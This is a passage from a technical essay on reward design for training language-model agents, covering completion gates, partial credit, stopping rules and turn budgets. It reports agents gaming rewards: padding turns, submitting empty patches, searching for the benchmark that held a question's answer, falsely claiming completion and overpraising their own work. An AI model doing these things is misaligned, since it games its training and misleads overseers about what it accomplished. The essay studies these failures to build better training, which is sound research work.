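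A completed attempt with repetition can score below an incomplete attempt without it. With r = 0.5, a completed attempt earns less than 0.3 once it takes more than 32 steps. Raising the floor of e to 0.7 would prevent this, since the lowest reward for completing the task with r = 0.5 would then be 0.35.

Training raised the agent's success rate with failing tools from 20.1% to 26.4%, and from 31.9% to 38.8% when alternative tools were available. Performance with working tools was essentially unchanged. These gains come from the whole training method, which also included notes on how to recover from tool failures and a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. Some of those tasks were impossible by design, so no attempt at them could earn more than 0.3. The repetition factor alone did not keep training stable, so Chen and colleagues also had to limit how far the model could drift from its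 original behaviour. Without that limit, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds as more than 80% of outputs became repetitive.

*CrossEnv*, the training method for tasks that span several software environments, gives more reward for incomplete work. Progress earns up to 0.85, and finishing adds at most 0.15. Part of the finishing bonus depends on speed. On the longer tasks, an agent earns all of that part if it finishes within 30 turns, half if it takes 35, and none if it takes 40. Finishing in fewer than 30 turns earns nothing extra, so the agent has no reason to skip a useful check to finish sooner than that.

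Partial credit in *CrossEnv* is also harder to exploit than the step rewards in the bug-fixing experiment. The agent earns credit only for a net gain in the number of task checks passed, so fifteen valid searches that don't change any check's result earn nothing. Without a gate, the agent can still stop early and keep its partial credit, but it has to do part of the task first.

### Rewarding the decision to stop

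In *REPLAN FOR ERROR RECOVERY*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) explicitly rewarded a model for ending an attempt correctly. They trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to direct a robot arm. At each turn, the model chooses to pick up an object, place it, return the arm to its resting position or declare that it is done.

A checker program scores each state s of the scene as q(s), the progress made minus a penalty for mistakes. For a turn that moves the scene from state s to state s′, the action reward is

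r_exec + q(s′) − q(s), for picking up or placing an object

r_exec + success(s′), for declaring that the task is done

where r_exec scores whether the call was valid and the arm could carry it out, and success(s′) indicates whether the task is complete. The reward for returning the arm to its resting position depends on how many more objects become visible. Every turn also receives an outcome reward for the whole attempt, which combines final progress, efficiency and whether the agent stopped correctly.

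An agent that declares success too early, or never declares the task done, misses the success reward but keeps what it earned for progress. The incentive to finish comes from an extra reward for ending correctly rather than from taking away progress rewards.

The training method limits how directly this incentive works. Wang and colleagues compare each turn only with turns of the same type, so they compare each "done" turn with the other "done" turns in the batch. This teaches the model which declarations were correct. An attempt that never ends with "done" adds nothing to that comparison, and the reward for stopping correctly affects it only through its other turns.

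The ablations show how much the parts of the reward mattered. Strict success means completing the task without misplacing anything or picking up an irrelevant object.

| Training | Completed the task | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| Full reward | 34.1% | 20.9% |
| No outcome reward | 30.6% | 11.8% |
| No action reward | 36.5% | 10.1% |
| Progress without penalties | 32.0% | 2.8% |

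Removing the outcome reward nearly halved the strict success rate. That reward includes terms for final progress and efficiency as well as for stopping, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding a correct ending. In the last row, rewarding progress without penalizing mistakes gave a much lower strict success rate than removing the whole action reward. An agent can advance a task carelessly, and a progress reward that ignores the damage reinforces the carelessness too.

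### Progress rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The term q(s′) − q(s) has the same form as potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Their method adds progress rewards in a way that cannot change which policy, or way of behaving, is best. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

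F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, meaning no discounting, the extra rewards over an attempt from s_0 to s_T add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The intermediate terms cancel, so an agent cannot gain by returning to earlier states. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at every ending, the total extra reward is −Φ(s_0), with or without discounting. Every attempt at a task starts in the same state, so every attempt receives the same extra amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

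An example robot task from Wang and colleagues shows how the cancellation works. The arm has to put a knife in a steamer and a Rubik's cube in a box. Before any scaling, the checker gives 0.5 for holding a target object and 1 for each object in its proper place, and subtracts 1 for a target in the wrong container. Picking up the knife earns 0.5, and placing it in the steamer earns another 0.5. If the arm puts the knife in the box by mistake, q falls from 0.5 to −1 and the agent loses 1.5. Picking the knife up again recovers the 1.5. The two changes cancel, so the agent cannot gain reward by making mistakes and repairing them.

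However, their reward does not meet the full conditions, because q does not return to 0 when the attempt ends. An agent that places one object and stops keeps the credit for it. The same is true of the progress term in *CrossEnv*. In both designs, this partial credit for the final state can make a safe, incomplete attempt more attractive than a risky attempt to finish.

For the bug-fixing agent, a designer might set Φ to 2 once the agent has opened the faulty file, 4 once it has edited that file, and 0 at every ending. Opening the file would earn 2, editing it would earn another 2, and submitting would then subtract 4. Repeated searches would earn nothing. An agent that ran out of turns after editing the file would also lose 4, because truncation is an ending too. Each attempt's total would therefore equal its outcome reward of −2, −1, 0 or 10.

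With the usual group-relative advantage, potential-based shaping has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every reward in a group and so leaves the advantages unchanged. It can help only if the training method gives separate credit to individual turns, as Wang and colleagues' method does. Shaping could then reinforce opening the right file even in an attempt that later fails. A designer who trains on one total reward per attempt has to choose between shaping that has no effect and partial credit that may change which policy is best.

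### Why a gate gives no such guarantee

Even with a gate, an agent's reward for progress depends on the path it takes. Suppose the bug-fixing agent can either submit on turn 5 or fill all 15 turns with valid calls, and filling the turns leaves it less time for the repair. The table uses the same rewards as before and shows the expected total for three strategies that always end with a real patch.

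| Strategy | Chance of solving | Outcome reward only | Gate opens for a real patch | Gate opens for a solved bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit on turn 5 | 50% | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Fill 15 turns | 40% | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Fill 15 turns | 20% | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |

Judged by the outcome alone, submitting on turn 5 is best. If any real patch opens the gate, the agent earns more by filling its turns, even when this cuts its chance of solving the bug from 50% to 20%. The stricter gate removes the incentive to accept a drop to 20%, but not a drop to 40%. An agent that fills its turns and solves 40% of bugs earns 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 on average, compared with 0.5 × 12 = 6 for submitting on turn 5.

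This distortion grows with the size of the progress rewards. Let S be the difference in reward between solving and failing, and B the most an agent can gain in progress rewards by changing its strategy. If any real patch opens the gate, the agent can increase its total reward with a change that lowers its chance of solving by up to B/S. In the example, B is 4 and S is 10, so its chance of solving could fall by as much as 40 percentage points.

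A designer can reduce the distortion by capping the total progress reward, for example at 1. The agent would reach this cap on its third valid call, and further padding would add no reward. Padding could then raise the agent's expected reward only if it lowered the chance of solving the bug by at most 10 percentage points. Dividing every step reward by six would also reduce the maximum to 1, but in a group where all patches fail, dividing by the standard deviation would scale the small differences back up. Training would then favour padding in that group as strongly as before, whereas the cap would give all failing patches from turn 3 onwards the same reward.

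## How the gate changes when an agent stops

A completion gate also affects when an agent chooses to end an attempt. More work may improve the result, but it uses up the budget, and an agent that runs out before submitting receives only u.

### The stopping rule

Let N be the expected score from submitting now, L the expected score if the agent works on and then submits, and r the risk that its budget runs out first. Submitting now earns more on average when

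N > (1 − r)·L + r·u

Suppose a coding agent has a partial repair worth 0.5, and five more turns would raise it to 0.8. If the agent has a 45% risk of running out of budget before it submits, and an unfinished attempt earns u = 0, continuing is worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 on average. That is less than 0.5, so the agent should submit now. A negative u would make early submission even more attractive.

| Risk of running out | Continuing, u = 0 | Continuing, u = −0.5 | Continuing, u = −2 |
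|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| 45% | 0.44 | 0.215 | −0.46 |
| Highest risk worth taking | 37.5% | 23% | 11% |

The last row comes from rearranging the rule. Continuing pays only if r is below (L − N) / (L − u).

At a 30% risk of running out, the agent should continue if u = 0 and submit if u = −0.5. Submitting gives up a 70% chance of a better repair, which is sensible if running out really would be that bad for the user. But if the developer chose −0.5 only to discourage endless searching, the penalty makes the agent stop too early. The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training makes submitting at such a point more common if attempts that submit there earn more on average than attempts that continue.

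Masking has the opposite effect because it removes attempts that run out of budget from the update. Training then compares the 0.5 reward for submitting with the 0.8 for continuing successfully, so continuing looks better however high the risk of running out. This fits the finding in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that models trained with a filter on overlong answers wrote longer answers when the length limit was generous.

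An agent faces the same choice again at every turn. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) handles this by adding up every possible stopping time. If an agent that reaches checkpoint t stops there with probability p_t, its expected return is

J = Σ q_t · γ^t · y_t, where q_t = p_t · (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)…(1 − p_(t−1))

Here y_t is the score of the action the agent would take if it stopped reasoning at checkpoint t, and γ is a discount for waiting. If one more checkpoint raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, waiting is better if γ is above 0.625. The method forces a stop at the last checkpoint, so the agent can't run out of budget. With a completion gate, the agent would not be forced to stop, and it would receive u if it never did.

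In a live attempt, nobody knows L in advance, and on some tasks it is hard to estimate. Gill and colleagues trained versions of their outcome predictor on partial attempts from three benchmarks. With a 90% confidence threshold, the predictor made a prediction on 45% of customer-service attempts and was right on 84% of those, while on function-calling tasks it made a prediction on 37% and was right on 90% of those. On AgentClinic, where the agent plays a doctor questioning simulated patients, its accuracy was near chance at every threshold. An agent may be no better at judging whether five more turns are worth the risk.

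### Equal scores, turn costs and turn rewards

If every finished attempt gets the same score, L equals N, and any risk of running out is a reason to submit at once. Sun and colleagues' gated agent was close to this situation because it could almost never earn the higher score. It submitted far more often without solving more bugs.

A penalty per turn makes an agent stop sooner. At a 10% risk and u = 0, five more turns gain the coding agent 0.22 on average, so submitting is better if the penalty is above 0.044 per turn.

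Rewarding each turn makes the agent stop later. When the risk of running out is 45%, continuing has an expected reward 0.06 lower than submitting. If the agent keeps its turn rewards after running out, a reward above 0.012 per turn makes continuing the better choice. If the gate withholds turn rewards from unfinished attempts, an agent that continues collects them only 55% of the time, so the reward must exceed 0.022 per turn.

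Under a gate, rewards the agent has already earned have the opposite effect, because the agent would lose them by running out. Suppose the coding agent has collected 2 in progress rewards. Submitting now earns 2.5, continuing successfully earns 2.8, and running out earns 0. Continuing is worthwhile only if the risk of running out is below 0.3 / 2.8, or about 11%, the same threshold as with a penalty of −2 and no progress rewards. A gate with u = 0 can therefore make an agent as cautious as a heavy penalty would.

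### Reward bias from episode endings

These effects were familiar in robotics before anyone trained language-model agents this way. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. Most such systems didn't specify a reward for what follows the end of an episode (the field's usual term for an attempt), so it defaulted to zero.

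That zero influenced when the agent chose to stop. The common reward −log(1 − D) is positive at every step, so an agent that ends the episode gives up further reward. If the reward is log D instead, each step adds a negative amount, and the agent scores higher by ending quickly, whether or not it has done the task.

In their smallest example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps, but an agent can step back to the start once after the first step and then repeat the route. The first step earns 0.3, the last earns 0.477, and stepping back earns about zero because the expert never does it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06. The detour would earn less only if the first step's reward were below about 2% of the last step's. Ng, Harada and Russell had described loops of this kind in 1999.

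Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything and so gave no information about the expert. A simulated one-legged robot still reached about a third of the expert's score. Every step earned the same positive reward and falling ended the episode, so the robot learned to stay up. But with the same kind of reward, a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible failed completely, even when given 600 human demonstrations. It learned the task once the discriminator also supplied a reward for the state after an episode ended, based on whether the expert's episodes ended there.

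A completion gate uses Q and u to put an explicit value on each ending. If an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task, an agent may collect the reward for ending without doing the work. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) identifies this weakness, which gates share.

Ending an episode can also act as a penalty, even when the ending itself earns zero reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop that ended the episode. The researchers set the reward for these interventions to zero throughout, but the agent still learned to avoid them above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Each stop cut off any reward the agent could have earned afterwards, and that loss outweighed everything else in the reward.

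### Time limits

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued that how a time limit should be treated depends on whether it is part of the task or only a convenience for training.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump and earn 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. It should jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell which step is last does best never to jump. In another example, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust how often they overtook.

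If the time limit exists only in training, the algorithm should treat the cutoff as an interruption rather than an ending, and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. A simulated hopping robot trained this way on episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. When the same robot was trained to do as well as possible within a fixed limit that it could see, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before time ran out, which gained distance but would be disastrous if the run continued.

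*Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020) combined the two lines of work by learning a reward for endings but not applying it when a time limit caused the ending. Training for language-model agents often can't do the same, because the group-relative method has no estimate of future reward to add at the cutoff. Li and colleagues have such an estimate but still count a cut-off answer as a failure.

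### A larger budget and a visible one

A larger budget lowers the risk r. If it cuts the coding agent's r from 45% to 10%, continuing becomes the better choice at every value of u in the table.

Longer attempts can take much more time to generate, and a weak agent may gain little from them. *Long-MDR* trained a nine-billion-parameter research agent with a limit on tool-calling turns that rose from 25 to 50 and then 75. Generating a batch of attempts averaged 14.8 minutes at the 25-turn limit and 25.3 minutes after the limit rose. In a separate run that allowed 75 turns from the start, validation scores were at first about the same as with 25 turns, then fell.

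Agents don't always use extra turns to work on the task. In one published training attempt, the agent made 75 tool calls to answer a question about a photograph of a hotel pool. It used at least seven of them to look for a benchmark that contained the question, including visits to pages that might give the answer.

Telling the agent how much budget remains helps it judge r, but not how much work is left or how much that work would improve the result. It may also encourage the agent to use its whole budget. *SWE-Master*'s agent saw its remaining budget during training and came to use most of its turns.

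### Scoring the work at the limit

Another remedy replaces u with a score for the work as it stands when the budget runs out. If the coding agent's repair would still score 0.5 at that point, continuing with a 45% risk of running out has an expected reward of 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.665. Even with half credit, as in *SWE-Master*, the expected reward is about 0.55, more than for submitting now. This removes the pressure to submit early, but full credit also leaves the agent no reason to submit.

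Stopping an attempt early also requires having something to score. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) stops coding attempts partway through and uses rubrics from a teacher model to predict the reward each would have earned. Such predictions are less reliable where success depends on the last few actions. Gholipour and colleagues similarly argue that cutting attempts short is a weaker option for agents when the reward depends strongly on a late action, because the training system may discard useful information along with the wasted computation.

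### Grading the finish

Once an attempt passes the gate, the agent has a reason to keep working only if better work earns more reward. When the score reflects quality, the coding agent will accept up to a 37.5% risk of earning nothing to improve its repair from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the grader gives both repairs the same score, the agent will again submit at once.

A flat bonus for finishing works against this. It raises N and L equally, so the gain from continuing stays the same while the loss from running out grows. A bonus of 0.5 has the same effect on the stopping rule as lowering u by 0.5.

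Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the few experiments that changed the reward for stopping. Their model draws an image, compares it with the request, and then either edits it or declares it done, with at most three edits. The main version subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the model declares an incorrect image done, and adds nothing beyond the reward for image quality when it declares a correct one done. A second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one.

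After 500 updates from the same starting model, the main version was 82% accurate and the second 79%. Of the second version's 116 failures, 112 were incorrect images that it had declared done.

Fan and colleagues calculate that the two added terms lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 100% to 50%, and they attribute this to the bonus reducing the loss from stopping. The editing penalty alone would have lowered it to 50%. If the image is correct with probability p, stopping loses 0.5 × (1 − p) on average and editing loses 0.5 × p, which are equal at p = 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that the reward for stopping relative to editing can cause premature stops, but it can't show which of the two terms was responsible.

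The main version has the opposite fault, since its model gains nothing by stopping unless further editing would make the image worse. In several of the published examples, the model kept editing images that had already passed the check. In one, the image correctly showed four giraffes, but the model counted three, tried to add another, and spoiled the image.

### Penalizing agents that give up

*Long-MDR* tries to discourage both giving up and running on. A judge model gives the final answer a score a, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

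R = z · max(0, a − 0.10·(idle + cap + loop + repeat) + 0.10·unforced)

where z is 0 if the agent ever made several tool calls in one turn, and 1 otherwise. Each of the other terms is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| idle | The attempt failed after fewer than three tool calls |
| cap | The attempt failed, and a turn used up its text allowance without producing a tool call or a correct answer |
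| loop | The attempt failed, and the agent kept repeating stock phrases that suggest it was stuck |
| repeat | The agent repeated a search exactly or almost exactly, even if its answer was correct |
| unforced | The answer was fully correct, and the environment had not instructed the agent to use a tool |

The cap penalty applies to the text written in a single turn, not to the limit of 75 turns. An agent that gives up after two searches loses 0.1, as does one that writes until its turn is cut off.

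Because the total cannot fall below zero, the idle penalty affects only answers that earn partial credit. A partly correct answer worth 0.3 earns 0.2 after two tool calls and 0.3 after three, so the agent can avoid the penalty by making one more call, useful or not. *Long-MDR* reports no ablation of these terms. It compares other parts of the training setup, such as the turn limit and early guidance from a stronger model, so there is no evidence that the penalties affected when the agent stopped.

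### Early stops in current agents

Agents built on current models often stop with work left to do. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, such as a new walker. The agent could take up to 150 actions and always saw how many remained. Of the 1,053 runs that missed a required outcome, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the finish tool, and 219 reached the action limit. In nearly all of those 744 runs, the agent had started on the work. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 were false.

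These agents seem to have stopped because they did not know what to do next. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a route known to work, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. An agent that sees no way forward expects little from continuing, so under the stopping rule it finishes even with plenty of budget left, and a larger budget would not help it much. Agents make a related mistake when they answer before a user has given all the facts.

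Some agents also hurry when they seem to act as if a limit is near. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in Devin, the company's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. When it appeared to treat its context window as nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Reminders at the start of the prompt were not enough, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition also turned on a window of one million tokens but used no more than 200,000 of them, which worked well.

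Anthropic, which makes the model, saw the same behaviour in its own long-running coding agents. Summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space did not solve the problem, so its engineers cleared the whole context and had a fresh agent continue from written notes. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour disappeared when they ran the same software with Opus 4.5, and the resets were no longer needed.

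Anthropic also found that agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is mediocre. In one test, an agent working alone built a program for making video games, but the characters in the games did not respond to the controls. Anthropic's engineers added a separate evaluator agent that agreed in advance with the builder on what "done" meant, tested the running program, and sent back work that fell short. This puts a completion test into the agent's working process instead of its training reward. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

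### Whether a completion reward is to blame

A reward that penalizes running out of budget could produce this kind of hurry, since the stopping rule favours submission as r rises, but none of these reports tested that explanation. Cognition's larger window changed the model's behaviour without retraining, which suggests that the apparent budget matters but doesn't show how the model came to respond to it. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.5, but that doesn't show what caused it either, because Anthropic's accounts don't describe what changed in training.

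Bad estimates can also cause an agent to submit too early. If the coding agent mistakes a 10% risk of running out for a 45% risk, it will submit for a reward of 0.5 when continuing had an expected reward of 0.72, even if its training reward was well designed.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, found some support for this. They gave six models versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, that fit well within the models' token limits. The models sometimes abandoned a puzzle, claiming that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Models overestimated the tokens needed by about 24% when they said a solution might be too long, and underestimated them by 19% otherwise. Fine-tuning on successful solutions without such statements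 reduced how often models made them by more than half.

The models gave their estimates after they finished writing, so the errors may have coincided with giving up rather than caused it. The puzzle results may also not apply to agents doing real work. Only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's failures on the puzzle came from giving up, yet Cognition and Anthropic had to work around that model's early stopping.

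## Training when few attempts finish

Under a completion gate, an agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is unfinished and receives the same reward u. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that the advantage in such a group is exactly zero, so there is not even a weak signal to amplify. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because it lowers the group's average by the same amount.

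### How often this happens

If all tasks are equally hard and an agent finishes a fraction p of its attempts, the probability that it finishes none of the eight attempts in a group is (1 − p)^8.

| Attempts that finish | Groups of 8 with none finished | Groups of 16 with none finished |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent finishes half of its attempts at 40% of the tasks and never finishes the others. It finishes 20% of its attempts overall, but about 60% of its groups contain no finished attempt. Agents finish long tasks even less often. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row and the agent gets each one right half the time, it finishes one attempt in 1,024 on average, or about one in every 128 groups of eight attempts.

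Without partial credit, up to 38% of the training tasks for Chen and colleagues' customer-service agent would have produced equal rewards because no attempt finished. The figure may include some tasks that the agent always completed, since those also produce equal rewards.

Groups whose attempts all earn the same reward also shrink the update from the other groups, because many training systems average the update over every attempt in the batch. In Zhai and Wang's household tasks, about 40% of the batch had zero advantage. Stopping groups of near-identical attempts early cut this to about 28%, and the gradient, which sets the size of the update, grew by 16%.

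A model can still learn when many training steps give it no signal. Verma nearly cancelled a run on hard mathematics problems because about 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps, where the average reward was 0.48. Verma recommends logging, from the first step, the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, and counting all-wrong and all-right groups separately.

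If no attempts finish, the agent may be unable to recover. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to read documents and answer questions, with a reward of −2 for an incomplete or badly formatted response. At step 50, 21% of responses broke the format. By step 150 all of them did, and none contained an answer. Every attempt then received −2, and the model did not recover. Adding a reward for each useful document prevented the collapse.

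The equal rewards explain why Dou's model could not recover, but not why it first got worse. Early on, many groups still contained both complete and incomplete attempts, and the penalty should have favoured the complete ones. Dou also used groups of only two attempts, and two attempts are much more likely than eight to all receive the same reward.

### Why a strict gate should come last

Verma's book recommends rewarding steps only when the task succeeds, but warns against doing this too early. When a new agent fails every attempt, a strict gate removes all the step rewards, and the agent has the same sparse signal that the step rewards were supposed to fix.

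Verma recommends dividing rewards by when they apply. Rewards and penalties for format, safety and repeated actions always apply. Progress earns reward only if a program confirms it in the environment, for example by checking that a form contains the correct values. Efficiency earns reward only after confirmed progress or success. This last gate is graded at first and becomes yes-or-no once the agent sometimes succeeds. Verma does not support this advice with an experiment comparing the two gates.

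A positive reward for format would break a completion gate if unfinished attempts could receive it. Penalties can instead give unfinished attempts different scores while keeping them all at or below zero.

The sensible order is to check the budget, train the agent to imitate finished examples, start with shorter tasks, add temporary partial credit, and only then tighten the gate. The first three steps don't change the reward, so they cannot give the agent a new way to earn it without finishing.

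### Check the budget

Verma's runs on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, show why the budget comes first. In the first version, the length cap cut off every attempt before the model could answer.

| Version | Length cap | Attempts cut off | Reward (maximum about 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 tokens | 100% | None usable, all outputs malformed |
| 2 | Longer, value not recorded | Fewer, share not recorded | Not recorded |
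| 3 | 1,024 tokens | About 3% | 2.96 |

No value of u could have helped the first version. When the reward is flat in a new run, Verma checks whether attempts are finishing, then whether the scoring program can find the answers, and then whether rewards vary within groups, before changing the algorithm.

Countdown is a short puzzle, but the agent that Wang and Ammanabrolu trained on programming tasks also improved only with the larger budget. A larger budget takes more computing time and won't help an agent that keeps repeating the same steps without making progress. Running the untrained model on a sample of tasks with twice the budget is a quick way to find out whether it needs a larger budget or is stuck.

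### Imitate finished attempts

If attempts have enough room to finish but don't, the agent may not have learned what a finished attempt looks like. Training it to imitate finished examples can teach it this. After imitation training alone, the bug-fixing agent later trained with Gated Reward Accumulation submitted 47.6% of its attempts. At that rate, if all bugs were equally hard, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain no submission.

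Most of those submissions were empty, however, so imitation can teach the closing move without the work that should come before it.

Imitation is also an easy way to test the training setup. In one of Verma's runs, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of worked solutions rose from 75.4% to 93.3% over 313 steps. This measure can mislead because the model sees the correct text before each token it predicts. When it has to write a whole solution itself, it may still wander and never reach an answer. Verma therefore also checks what the model writes unaided. For a completion gate, this check should measure the share of unaided attempts that finish.

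### Begin with shorter or easier tasks

Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning used a task the model could never do. The reward stayed at zero for 156 steps and began to climb only after Verma switched to an easier task and raised the difficulty gradually.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested training methods on a task where the model started with no successes. Several methods designed for this situation, including rewards for intermediate steps, never produced a success on the test set. Mixing easier examples into the training data worked, even though the model was rewarded only for correct final answers.

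The easier tasks have to exercise the skill that the target tasks require. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write programs for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target puzzles asked for programs that recognize a given sequence of colours. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised matching colour patterns and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers. The two kinds of practice were about equally hard, but only pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles.

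Short tasks may create another risk under a completion gate. An agent that earns its first rewards by submitting on turn 3 could keep submitting early on tasks that need 50 turns. These experiments did not test for this, so a developer should track when the agent stops as tasks get longer.

### Allow partial credit, then withdraw it

Partial credit gives unfinished or failed attempts different scores, so the model can learn from a group of attempts before any of them succeeds. Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence for using it temporarily. Their model solved none of the target puzzles with 128 tries at each, and training on a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 training steps, with under 1% of programs passing every test.

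At that point they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps almost nothing seemed to change, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The large batches help explain how the model learned from so few successes. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate would have produced about three successes every four steps.

The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program ever passed them all. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on reasoning tasks, where one model's average reward for intermediate steps climbed to about 0.6 while it got no answers exactly right. A developer should therefore track the share of finished attempts separately from the reward.

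*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting benefit from partial credit on ordinary programming problems. The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter model after 768 steps.

| Reward | Solved in one try | Solved in at least one of 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| All tests must pass | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 40.9% | 55.6% |
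| Share of tests for 256 steps, then all must pass | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass most tests, while a nearly correct one may fail many because of a small mistake.

The two studies can both be right, because Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the problems and so had plenty of successes to learn from under a pass-or-fail reward, while the Manufactoria model had none. Partial credit is therefore most useful for getting the first successes, and is a good candidate for removal afterwards, as Kimi K2.5's developers did with their finishing bonus.

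A completion gate can give unfinished attempts partial credit if their rewards stay below zero. For a coding agent, the unfinished reward u could be −1 plus half the share of tests that the unsubmitted repair passes. In a group of eight unfinished attempts, suppose two repairs pass half the tests and the other six pass none. Their rewards are −0.75 and −1, and their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If one of the two better attempts had submitted a failing patch for a reward of 0, its advantage would have been +2.56, compared with +0.28 for the other better attempt and −0.47 for the rest. The agent can therefore learn from partial progress when no attempt finishes, but when one does, it gets the largest advantage.

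Yang and colleagues give partial credit only in groups where every attempt earns zero. Their method scores each of these attempts by the share of its steps that led to an observation new to that attempt. An agent that opens ten different drawers scores higher than one that opens the same drawer ten times. If any attempt in a group earns a reward, the method automatically drops this score and uses the ordinary advantages. It improved on several standard methods in household and shopping tasks.

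An attempt can see new things without getting closer to the goal. When Yang and colleagues restarted failed attempts from where they had ended, those with higher scores did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their method also checks whether the average reward is exactly zero, so a designer using a negative u would have to change that check.

### Tighten the gate

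Each stricter completion test lowers the share of attempts that pass, so groups in which every attempt gets the same reward can reappear. The table shows the size of this effect for the bug-fixing agent at step 75, assuming that all bugs are equally hard and that all attempts that fail the test receive the same reward.

| Test of completion | Attempts that pass | Groups of 8 with none passing |
|---|---|---|
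| The agent submits | 93.8% | Almost none |
| The agent submits a real change | 22.4% | 13% |
| The patch fixes the bug | 0.2% | 98% |

Moving from the first test to the second would have been reasonable at this point and would have dealt with the empty patches. The third would have left almost nothing to learn from, so the strictest threshold in Gated Reward Accumulation had to rely on its separate outcome scale.

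The formula for groups gives a rough guide to when to introduce the stricter test. If about 8% of attempts pass it, half of all groups of eight will contain at least one passing attempt, and if about 25% pass, nine in ten groups will. A developer can measure the pass rate before making the change by applying the stricter test to recent attempts.

### Training without finishing

Contextual Early Reward, the method in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trains a coding agent without requiring attempts to finish. It uses only the first 40 turns of each attempt and no final test result, so it doesn't need a completion gate.

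The preparation does use finished attempts. For each training task, a strong teacher model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares the opening turns of past attempts that passed the tests with those of attempts that failed. It then writes a weighted checklist of behaviours that distinguish passing attempts from failing ones, such as finding the cause of the bug or checking a repair for side effects. During training, a cheaper model scores eight new attempts against the checklist, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group average. The system discards groups whose attempts look too similar to rank.

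The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 250 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 200 others, repeating this with three different splits.

| Training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full attempts, scored by tests | 49.7% |
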